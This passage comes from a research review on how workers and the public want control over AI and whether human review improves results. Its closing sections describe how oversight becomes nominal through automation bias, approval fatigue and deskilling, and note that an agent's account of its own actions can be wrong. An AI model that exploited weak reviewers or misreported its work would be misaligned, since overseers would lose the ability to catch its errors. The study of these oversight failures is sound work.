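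Shao and colleagues checked their results on 238 tasks for which workers mostly agreed and the average was far from the overall mean. The four zones had almost the same shares as before. This supports the broad proportions, but it is little evidence that the results for the other 606 tasks are reliable, because on those tasks workers agreed less or the average was closer to the overall mean.

People who do the same task also disagreed about how much control they want. A bank that surveyed its credit analysts and gave them all the average level of control would probably disappoint many of them. People with more than ten years in their occupation wanted slightly more automation than those with one or two years, by 0.23 points on the five-point scale.

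The capability ratings are also badly out of date. In early 2025 the experts considered human involvement essential to most of the work in only two occupations, aerospace engineering and mathematics. One mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment", which is no longer a reasonable description of AI in mathematics. Agents have improved since then, so experts would presumably consider less human involvement necessary for many tasks. Unless the involvement workers want has fallen at a similar pace, they now want more than is technically necessary on more than 47.5% of tasks.

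### Delegating the work but keeping the decision

WorkBank measured desire for automation on a single scale, so workers had no obvious way to say that they wanted an agent to do everything except make the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues let people give more detailed answers. Between April and July 2026, their 289 respondents each rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, giving 2,601 ratings. The five workplace scenarios were processing expenses, applying for jobs, hiring, monitoring computers for security threats, and writing messages about matters such as pay.

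People rated how much of a task they wanted AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Their ratings averaged 1.96 for the workplace scenarios, compared with 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in only 11.1% of the workplace ratings. Across all nine areas, they trusted a human-AI team about as much as a human worker, and trusted both more than an AI alone.

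These responses are weaker evidence about workers than WORKBank, because respondents did not need to have done a task to rate it, and someone applying for a job is not yet an employee. All the respondents had used AI before, and 61.9% had a positive attitude to it, yet they seldom wanted to hand over a workplace task completely.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe how they would like the AI to perform the task. In 48.0% of the classifiable answers, people wanted the AI to carry out the task or take an action itself. In 66.2% they wanted help or collaboration, and a quarter of the answers contained both. One respondent wanted an agent to adjust a health routine "autonomously" but also wanted "to approve and review major changes". From answers like this, the researchers conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps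 authority over the consequential decisions.

Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping the final say, but the question did not mention approval, so the figure includes only people who raised it unprompted. Many others may have taken their final say for granted. Wheeler and colleagues also asked only people who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task, which left out those most opposed to delegating it. The share who want the final say is therefore probably higher, but these answers don't show how much higher.

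Earlier workshops support this. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes sessions in which 54 knowledge workers from seven industries often expected AI to do menial work under human review, and worried about losing skills and about work becoming dehumanised. The paper also cautions that all this research mostly examines what workers want AI to do, not how they fare once an employer has installed it. Workers' preferences could change with experience, for example if an analyst who liked the idea of approving every loan had to approve four hundred of them.

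### Is AI taking the enjoyable work?

The usual promise of automation is that machines will take the drudgery and leave people the interesting work. To test this, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on how much each one called for new ideas, made them happy, gave them freedom and built relationships. They then had the language model GPT-4o imitate the workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks, and compared tasks more exposed to AI with those less exposed. A task is exposed if current or near-term AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot, which the researchers estimated from patents.

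The tasks more exposed to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed ones depended more on noticing emotions, meeting in person and maintaining relationships. Ranjit and colleagues warn of "mass demoralization" if AI takes over the parts of their jobs that people like.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Ranjit and colleagues treated differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale as meaningful. When they used only the human ratings, six of the seven main differences held up, all except the one for creativity. The human sample was also small. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), which appears to use the same workers and tasks, reports 620 ratings, or fewer than four per task.

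Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, tested the same promise against official ratings of working conditions in 754 US occupations. Within broad families of occupations, those more exposed to AI had fewer dull, dirty or dangerous conditions. An occupation one standard deviation higher on exposure to language models scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on them. Much of this gap reflects the difference between desk work and physical work. When Yu accounted for physical demands, required training and wages, the gap shrank to about 0.10 and could not be distinguished from zero. With a second measure of exposure, based on the abilities a job requires, a gap of 0.19 remained.

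Yu split "dull" into repetitive or machine-paced work and having little say over one's tasks and priorities. Workers in occupations more exposed to language models tended to have more say. This link was clearer than the one between exposure and repetition, which was weak and uncertain. Yu did not formally test whether the two links differ, so the contrast is tentative.

Ranjit and colleagues also found that workers have more freedom in jobs more exposed to AI, but both studies draw on the same government catalogue, so they are not fully independent. If the pattern is right, AI is most capable in the jobs where people have the most control to lose. The pattern is compatible with WORKBank's findings, because jobs with plenty of freedom still contain dull tasks. A tax preparer, for example, can enjoy working out a difficult return and still want to hand appointment scheduling to AI.

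Neither study shows what workers want to keep. Yu says so directly, and mentions research in which assembly workers valued parts of their physical and social work but wanted less rushing and fewer safety problems. An outsider might have automated the lifting instead of giving the workers more time.

### What developers would build

People who build AI systems may disagree with the people who will use them about how the systems should behave. Ranjit and colleagues asked 197 developers how they would design an AI system for the same 171 tasks, and asked the workers how they would want it to behave. The largest gap was that workers wanted a straightforward system while developers planned a polite one, a difference that was significant in 16 of the 19 sectors. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual and remain open to challenge.

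How tolerant a system is has much more to do with control than how polite or blunt it is. Workers in education, social services and management wanted more tolerant systems, while developers leaned towards strict ones. Ranjit and colleagues give the example of accepting late coursework without a disproportionate penalty. A teacher whose software does not allow exceptions no longer fully controls that decision, even if she enters every mark herself.

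The sector figures come from GPT-4o's imitations of both groups, although the human ratings closely reproduced the gap between straightforward and polite. Both surveys ended with the HAS question, but the main comparison is about the AI's character, so it is not evidence that developers want workers to have less authority. The developers were a general sample of technical workers, not the designers of any particular product.

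### Which reasons for keeping control would better AI remove?

Four reasons for keeping control recur in these studies: distrust of AI, fear of losing a job, enjoyment of the work and a sense that it is meaningful. Better AI affects these reasons in very different ways.

Distrust is the reason workers mention most. When Shao and colleagues asked people how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, 28.0% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of these, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or capable enough, 23.0% feared being replaced and 16.3% were concerned that it lacked human qualities. About 13% of all the workers surveyed therefore raised distrust and about 6% raised replacement, though Stanford HAI's summary presents the percentages for the smaller group as shares of everyone surveyed. One worker who already used AI for research said, "I review every answer because we cannot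 rely on its accuracy." Someone like that might stop reviewing if the answers became reliable.

Trust was also the strongest predictor of wanting automation in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. When people trusted an AI one point more on a five-point scale, their desired level of automation was 0.47 points higher, after adjustment for other factors. This does not prove that trust causes people to delegate, since people who are keen to delegate may talk themselves into trusting the AI. Both this survey and the one by Shao and colleagues told people to assume that the AI could do the task completely. If respondents had taken this literally, doubts about the AI's competence should not have affected their answers. Those doubts probably did affect them, so some of the low desire for automation in WORKBank is likely to reflect distrust that better AI could remove.

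Better performance may not be enough unless workers see it. Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, by 0.16 points. This may be because experience builds trust, but people who like AI are also more likely to have tried it.

In WORKBank, workers were less keen to automate tasks when they worried more about being replaced (correlation −0.22). Making an agent more accurate won't reduce this fear, because a more capable agent gives workers more to worry about. Employers could reduce it by promising to keep workers on or retrain them.

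Enjoyment had a slightly stronger link with resistance to automation, a correlation of −0.28. An illustrator who likes drawing will still like it when a machine can draw well. Better AI could help by taking over the invoices, leaving more time for drawing, but it could also lead the employer to automate the drawing, which may offer most of the savings. The illustrator's enjoyment benefits the customer only if it improves the work, so an employer could reasonably question its value. It might still be worth a lot to the employer if people who lose the best part of their job demand higher pay or leave.

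The evidence on meaning is weaker. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who feared that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, but only by 0.08 points for each extra point of worry. A task's effect on people's long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference once other factors were included. Most of the scenarios were everyday tasks such as booking travel, so meaning may matter more to people who have spent twenty years in a profession.

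The four reasons also lead people to want different kinds of control. Someone who distrusts an agent needs to be able to check and reject its work, but doesn't need to do the work personally. Someone who enjoys a task wants to do it, and may not mind if a colleague or even a machine approves the result. A worker who fears for her job may accept either doing the work or checking it, as long as the employer still needs her. Giving everyone a button to approve the agent's work therefore helps workers who distrust the agent, but does little for those who enjoyed doing the work themselves.

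WORKBank cannot show how much of the Red Light Zone each reason accounts for, because Shao and colleagues surveyed each worker only once. A useful follow-up would have the same workers use a current agent on their own tasks for a few months and then rate those tasks again. If the agent proved reliable, tasks that workers had kept out of distrust should move to the Green Light Zone, while those they had kept for enjoyment or job security should stay in the Red Light Zone.

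## Would objections to AI fade if it performed better?

Workers can object when an employer gives work to AI, but so can patients, parents, customers and voters, most of whom have no job at stake. A *performance-based objection* fades once the AI is good and cheap enough, while a *principle-based objection* remains however well the AI performs. A bank whose customers doubt its lending agent's accuracy can wait for a better agent, but a better agent won't satisfy customers who think no machine should judge whether a person deserves credit.

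### What the public would hand over

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Friis and Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate these objections. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did each job better than people and cost less. The public supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI of the time and 58% with the imagined AI. It found automation morally repugnant in 12% of occupations. The other figures in the table are derived from these three.

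| Public view of automating the occupation | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Supports it with 2025 AI | 30% |
| Supports it only if AI is better and cheaper than people | 28% |
| Does not support it even then, but does not find it strongly repugnant | 30% |
| Finds it morally repugnant | 12% |

Performance seems to explain a large part of the public's resistance to AI, but perhaps not most of it. The public initially withheld support for AI in 70% of occupations. Better, cheaper AI won support in 28% of all occupations, or 40% of those where the public had withheld it. Opposition may also have softened in other occupations without turning into support. Friis and Riley draw a stronger conclusion, quoted in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, that "most resistance is contingent on perceived capability".

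The third row of the table is the hardest to explain. According to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article on the study republished by the Shanghai university SUFE, better technology alone did not win support for automating nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians or bakers. People may not have believed that AI could operate a reactor flawlessly, in which case they were still objecting to its performance. That seems less likely for bakers. Some respondents may have been worried about bakers' jobs, or may like knowing that a person made their bread.

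The imagined AI was also both better and cheaper, so the survey cannot separate the effects of quality and cost. Saving money can itself be a reason to object. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), which examined people's reasons for accepting or rejecting particular uses of AI, one participant approved of developing an AI primary school teacher but would oppose it if the purpose "was to replace teachers with the ai to save money".

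Support for AI that assists human workers was 94% with current AI and 96% with the imagined one, far higher than support for AI that replaces them. People who would not accept an AI therapist may therefore accept a therapist who uses AI to write up notes. But "assist" is broad enough to include a loan officer who has an AI agent do all the analysis and approves whatever it recommends.

The overall percentages are more reliable than the results for particular occupations. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so a different 25 people could easily have moved a borderline occupation to an adjacent row.

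### Repugnance

Friis and Riley developed a 1-to-7 scale for moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a role is inherently wrong whatever the benefits. The scale covers concerns about human dignity and betrayal, and the belief that some things are forbidden. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on a market design blog, lists the highest and lowest scores.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
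|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The highest-scoring occupations have little else in common. An AI athlete that runs faster doesn't answer the objection, because a race between machines may be worth watching but is a different event from a race between people. Clergy and therapists offer a relationship with another person, though a patient might also care about getting better. Administrative law judges, who decide disputes over matters such as benefits, are the only people in the top five whose main work is to exercise authority over others.

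People who object to AI judges may still accept AI in moral matters when it doesn't make the decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) argues that people who dislike AI as a moral decision-maker may prefer it to humans for checking that others have followed moral rules. Friis and Riley's results only partly fit this, because their examples of jobs where the public resists capable AI include fraud examiner, which involves roughly that kind of checking.

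Friis and Riley sort occupations into zones by how repugnant people find automating them and whether AI is technically able to do the work. In "moral friction" zones, AI could do the work but people reject it, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. In "latent" zones, people would accept automation but the technology isn't ready, as with cashiers and conveyor operators. These resemble the Red Light and R&D Opportunity Zones in the survey by Shao and colleagues, except that here the public is judging other people's jobs.

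Public resistance to AI protects some workers more than others. A file clerk has as much reason to fear unemployment as a family therapist, but can expect much less public sympathy. The occupations people want to shield from AI tend to pay more, and white workers and women tend to be overrepresented in them. Friis and Riley warn that resistance could therefore widen economic and racial inequality while partly reducing gender inequality.

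### Objections that ignore consequences

People with a high repugnance score might still change their minds. Psychologists have more direct tests for moral conviction, and *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* applied three of them to representative samples of Americans. Consequence insensitivity means opposing a practice however great its benefits. Quantity insensitivity means thinking a little of it is as wrong as a lot, and universalism means thinking it wrong everywhere, even where people approve of it.

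Outright opponents were a minority of respondents for every AI application in the study, ranging from 6% to 44%. But most opponents gave answers that fit moral conviction. In an earlier version of the paper, this was true for three of the four applications (AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI). So most people may be open to persuasion about AI even if most opponents are not.

Attitudes to the different applications were also closely related. One general moral sentiment about AI explained them better than separate judgements about each application did. This and the huge differences Friis and Riley found between clergy and file clerks can both be true. Someone who disapproves of AI in general may rate every use lower than a neighbour does, while both people find an AI priest worse than an AI clerk.

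People with moral objections to AI usually gave practical reasons for them, so it is hard to tell from their answers whether better performance would change their minds. A customer who complains that an AI makes mistakes might go on objecting after the mistakes stop. Some of the distrust that workers express may also come from moral objections. But practical reasons can be sincere, and someone who thinks AI art is wrong can still correctly point out an error that an AI made in a legal brief.

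### Predicting which uses people reject

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, examined what makes one use of AI more acceptable than another. Each of 589 American participants saw 12 uses from a list of 100, ticked which of five qualities applied to each use, and rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

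People agreed fairly well about what was acceptable. Differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in ratings, a much larger share than differences between tasks did in the survey by Shao and colleagues. But the uses ranged from good manners to nuclear war, and a list that varied is bound to produce more agreement than a list of office tasks.

The table shows, for each quality, how much a use's acceptability is predicted to change if the share of people who see that quality in it rises from none to everyone. Eriksson and colleagues estimated the changes separately for personal uses and uses by organisations. The last column is an interpretation, not a finding of the study.

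| Quality | Personal uses | Organisational uses | Would better AI change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 | Mostly |
| Creates benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) | Yes |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 | No |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 | Not directly |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 | Not by itself |

Suppose 60% of people call an organisation's use of AI risky and 60% call it unnatural. If better AI removed all the perceived risk, the model predicts that acceptability would rise by about one point, but it would still be about 1.6 points lower than if nobody called the use unnatural. Real opinions might not change this way, because the model describes differences between existing uses, not what happens when one use improves.

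The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation between uses, and risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. But the qualities overlap. People tended to see less benefit in the uses they called unnatural, so these figures don't cleanly separate objections about performance from objections of principle. Someone who already dislikes a use might also say it has every bad quality on the list. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the answers of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot but much less than 91.4%.

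### What people pay to keep a decision

People can answer "never" in a survey without giving anything up. Economists have tried to find out what people will give up to keep control of a decision, although their experiments involve handing it to another person rather than to an AI.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a game between two people, a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to run a project and can keep it or hand it over to the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and decides how much effort to pay for. More effort makes success more likely, and the result affects both players' earnings. The principal states the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the right. At that level of effort, she finds keeping the right and delegating it equally attractive.

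At that point, each choice amounts to a lottery with known odds and prizes. In the second part of the experiment, the principal puts a cash value on both lotteries without being reminded that they come from the game. If she cared only about money, they should be worth the same to her. On average, principals valued the lottery from delegating 16.7% more than the lottery from keeping control. It is as if they had turned down a lottery worth $11.67 for one worth $10 so that they could decide for themselves.

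Bartling and colleagues found that most participants valued making the decision themselves, and the effect appeared in all ten versions of the game. People valued it more when more was at stake. They also valued it more when the two players' interests were closer, so fear of what the other player would do was not their only reason for keeping control. If this carries over to AI, people may still resist handing decisions to an agent whose goals exactly match their own.

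In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants previewed quiz questions and estimated the chance that they, or an anonymous partner, would answer each one correctly. They then chose repeatedly between receiving $20 if they got one question right and receiving $20 if their partner got another right. Based on these estimates, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of choices, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

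Participants varied widely around the average. In a 2012 version of the paper, the most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants would pay for control, and some would pay to avoid it. So an employer who gives everyone the final say may please a minority and burden people who would rather not have it. Telling participants more about their partner's ability did little to reduce the premium, which suggests that uncertainty about the partner was not the only reason they would pay for control.

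These experiments support including v in the formula for what a review is worth, where v is the value people place on a human decision for its own sake. They also suggest that v should grow with the size of the loan instead of staying at €25. But they measure what people would pay to decide for themselves, not what a loan applicant would pay to have a human decide.

People may also be content with a small share of control, in which case giving it to them would sacrifice little performance. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on *algorithm aversion*, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it predicts better than people do. They found that people would not use algorithms far better than themselves unless they could have some small effect on the prediction. If people objected only to the algorithm's errors,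 a small adjustment should hardly have satisfied them, since the algorithm would still determine most of the prediction.

A bank could let its analysts move the agent's estimate of an applicant's chance of default up or down by as much as one percentage point. If the bank lends when that chance is below 4%, the analysts could adjust every estimate but change the decision only for applicants whom the agent put between 3% and 5%. The bank would keep most of the agent's accuracy, and the analysts might be more willing to use the agent. But if few applicants fall in that range, the arrangement could mislead the analysts, who would have almost no control over who gets a loan and may be satisfied only because they haven't noticed.

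### Reputation as a reason to overrule AI

People may also keep a decision because of how it looks to others. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in a field experiment with 450 American freelancers hired through Upwork. The freelancers sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, they picked a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

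Every worker earned $10, and 30% would get a second job at twice the pay. A human-resources specialist scored the workers, and a better score improved their chances of getting the second job. Workers in the private group knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy. Workers in the public group knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| Outcome | AI use hidden from evaluator | AI use visible to evaluator |
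|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Letting the evaluator see workers' AI use led each worker to make about two fewer switches and give between one and two fewer correct answers. Workers also spent 10% longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at telling when to switch. Both groups would have done better by always taking the AI's answer, which was correct about 85% of the time.

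The workers were protecting their reputations, even though the specialist was told to judge only how accurate the workers would be on the same task with the same AI. A third group of workers learned that the specialist knew they had been carefully selected and had good track records. This group also held back from using the AI, so the reassurance did not help.

Almog let workers choose whether public feedback would highlight their effort, their skill or their confidence in their judgement, to find out what they were afraid of. The share choosing confidence in their judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. Workers seem to have worried more about looking unable to think for themselves than about looking lazy.

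The fear was reasonable. Almog later had some of the workers rate one another, and paid them more if the person they were paired with was accurate. They still marked down AI use, treating three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer. In Almog's model, a worker should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below the AI's accuracy minus the penalty for switching. If the AI is 85% accurate and the penalty is about a third of a wrong answer, she should switch only when she is less than about 52% sure. A worker who is 60% sure should therefore keep her answer if she wants to impress a colleague like these, although switching would raise her chance of being right by 25 percentage points.

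Reputation is a separate motive, because these workers need not have doubted the AI or found it morally wrong. Better performance might not weaken this motive. As an AI improves, following it makes more sense, but a worker who always follows it gives an employer less evidence of their own skill. Almog cites a 2025 experiment in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. In an office where people admire independent judgement, workers probably sometimes overrule an AI just to impress others.

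Employers could hide individual records of AI use from the managers who decide on promotions, but those managers might then miss an analyst who approves every loan without reading it. In some workplaces, social pressure may instead push workers towards AI, if managers reward staff for using it as much as possible. Almog's model predicts that accuracy would suffer there too, because workers would follow the AI even when their own answer was more likely to be right.

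### Do "never" answers survive experience?

People's stated objections to AI can differ from their actual choices, and neither is always the better guide. Riley points out that people easily support automation in a hypothetical question but may be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening". The survey also did not ask people about automating their own occupations. Support could therefore fall as AI arrives, even if it performs as well as respondents were asked to imagine.

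Concern about reputation can also distort surveys. Almog cites research in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey, presumably because they thought using AI looked bad. If so, people may also be embarrassed to say they approve of it, and surveys would then overstate opposition.

Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, automated customer service was among the five uses of AI that participants had the most experience with, but customers may talk to a chatbot because the company offers nothing else. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 29% of employees said they had sabotaged their employer's AI strategy. But the survey's definition of sabotage included using unauthorised AI tools, which does not suggest opposition to AI. One of the two firms behind the survey,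 Writer, sells AI to businesses.

The best evidence that moral objections affect behaviour comes from the final study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. Participants from two earlier surveys returned 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, so their earlier attitudes still predicted their behaviour, even when acting on them meant giving up an advantage. The reduction was only partial, however, and some people with strong objections presumably used the AI anyway.

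Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use of AI rated it as more acceptable, less risky and less unnatural. The typical correlation between experience and acceptability was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. Much of this link could arise because people who approve of AI are more likely to try it. That explanation is weaker for organisational uses, which people often encounter without choosing them. The lower correlation for those uses is consistent with choice explaining part of the link and experience explaining the rest, but a survey at a single point in time cannot confirm this.

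Objections to other practices and technologies have sometimes faded and sometimes lasted. The medieval Church condemned charging interest on loans, but banks now do it routinely with little protest. Opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops has lasted for decades in some countries, despite considerable experience with both. These cases are little help in predicting whether objections to AI therapists would fade.

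Asking what people want from each role may be more useful. Someone who objects to an AI therapist because it seems unnatural could well stop objecting after they or their friends try one and find that it helps. Someone who wants another person to know what they are going through would still not get that from an AI that is better at reducing their symptoms. Friis and Riley's scale gives both people the same high score. A trial could distinguish them by offering patients a choice between a human therapist and an AI with better results, varying the price difference, and repeating the offer after they had tried both.

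## Does human control improve the result?

Many people who want a person in charge of AI-assisted work expect that person to make the result safer or more accurate. Testing this requires comparing a person using the AI with both the person alone and the AI alone. For example, a doctor may do better with an AI than without it, but still do worse than the AI alone. In that case, the hospital would be right to buy the AI, but its patients would be better off if the doctor could not overrule it.

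### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, an AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the results are directly relevant to who should decide. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

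| Comparison | 2024 review (mostly older kinds of AI) | 2026 review (generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 result suggests that this loss persists, though it had seemed to be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction when it counted only studies from 2022–23.

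That result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the newer review, because the rest come without a measurement of the AI alone. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Both reviews set a demanding benchmark, because the researchers could see afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, while an employer has to guess in advance.

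In the 2024 review, the benefit of combining a person with an AI depended on which was better alone, and this matters more than the averages. Combinations beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks.

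| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Researchers suggest that human control improves results on some tasks because people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, but if it is, giving people the final say will do more harm as AI improves. People now improve the results on bird images, but they would probably make them worse if the AI reached 95% accuracy.

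Combining people's answers with those of a more recent model improved accuracy only slightly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 1,886 questions on general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the questions used for the comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answer 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers' best simple method, which chose between the two according to how confident each was, reached only 69.3% because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

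Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in a test set of 122. People improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could be chance. They mostly adopted its good answers rather than catching its bad ones. The participants were not experts, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a specialist would catch.

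### Why advice from a good AI may not help an expert

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked in four ways: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the chance of disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI saw only the X-ray. Because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored everyone against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

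The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% of the way towards them, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. AI estimates that strongly indicated a disease was absent improved the radiologists' assessments, while uncertain estimates made them worse. Paying the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, so laziness probably doesn't explain why the AI failed to help on average.

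Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's score would multiply the odds by 4 for someone who had not seen the image. But the score mostly reflects the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives a 27% chance. If she treats it as independent evidence, she gets 50%. If she also gives the AI too little weight and only doubles her odds, she gets 33%, which is still too high.

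In the researchers' model, AI advice does harm when a radiologist counts the same evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight would not be harmful by itself, because she would still learn something from it. The researchers conclude that a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. If radiologists combined the AI's advice with their own judgment correctly, it would be worth giving them that advice much more often, so training might change the conclusion. The algorithm dates from 2019, and the participants had practised on only fifty examples. A radiologist who had used one system for a year might know better when to trust it.

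### How control becomes nominal

The radiologists made their own judgments, but some people have only *nominal control*, meaning they have a formal right to decide but time, information or incentives leave them little chance of using it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

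The process usually starts with an accurate machine. Suppose the bank's analyst has to approve 40 of the lending agent's recommendations a day. If 1% of them are wrong, she gets a wrong one every two or three days, and if 0.1% are wrong, about every five weeks. She seldom finds out whether she missed one, because a bad loan may take a year to default. Almost everything she experiences at work gives her reason to think that checking makes no difference.

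The analyst's attention fades. Bainbridge noted that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. The analyst may still open every file, but she begins to rely on whether it looks familiar instead of reading it.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, then affects her review. The recommendation is at the top of the file, so she reads the bank statements expecting them to support it. A payment that would have puzzled her without the recommendation now looks like something the agent must have taken into account.

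A reviewer with 40 files to get through in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes half an hour, she can check only 16 and has to approve the other 24 without checking them, however conscientious she is. She can approve the agent's decision with one click, but overruling it takes more time because she has to write down her reasons and explain the delay to the applicant.

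The rates at each step multiply. If she properly checks 40% of the files, notices 60% of the errors in those, and acts on 80% of the errors she notices, she stops 19% of the agent's errors. None of these rates looks alarming alone, but about four errors in five get past her. In the formula for what a review is worth, the reviewer's correction rate would then be 19%, not the 60% used in the earlier example.

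Skill is the last part to go and the hardest to restore. After a few years, the analyst no longer assesses loans from scratch, and newer colleagues never have. If she now notices only 30% of the errors in the files she checks, she stops fewer than one in ten errors overall, though she would still sign every loan. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

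However, some reviewers have the opposite problem to automation bias. The radiologists relied on the AI too little, and so did the freelancers in Almog's experiment. Automation bias leaves the AI's errors in place, but reviewers who trust the AI too little add new ones. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore improve results in one office and worsen them in another.

### Do AI agents wear down the people who oversee them?

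Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and put it more sharply: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They think how companies now design and deploy agents makes effective oversight less likely, even when the companies ask for it.

Agents are harder to oversee than older software. A system that predicts loan defaults produces one number to check, while an agent produces plans, searches, tool calls and messages to other agents faster than anyone can read them, and its account of what it did can be wrong. The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the job finished. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable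 guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

People who use an agent also do less of the thinking that oversight requires. People who no longer look for evidence or compare explanations get worse at both, and people who learn a job with an agent may never become good enough to spot its mistakes. Experts can miss mistakes too, especially just outside their speciality, for example when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

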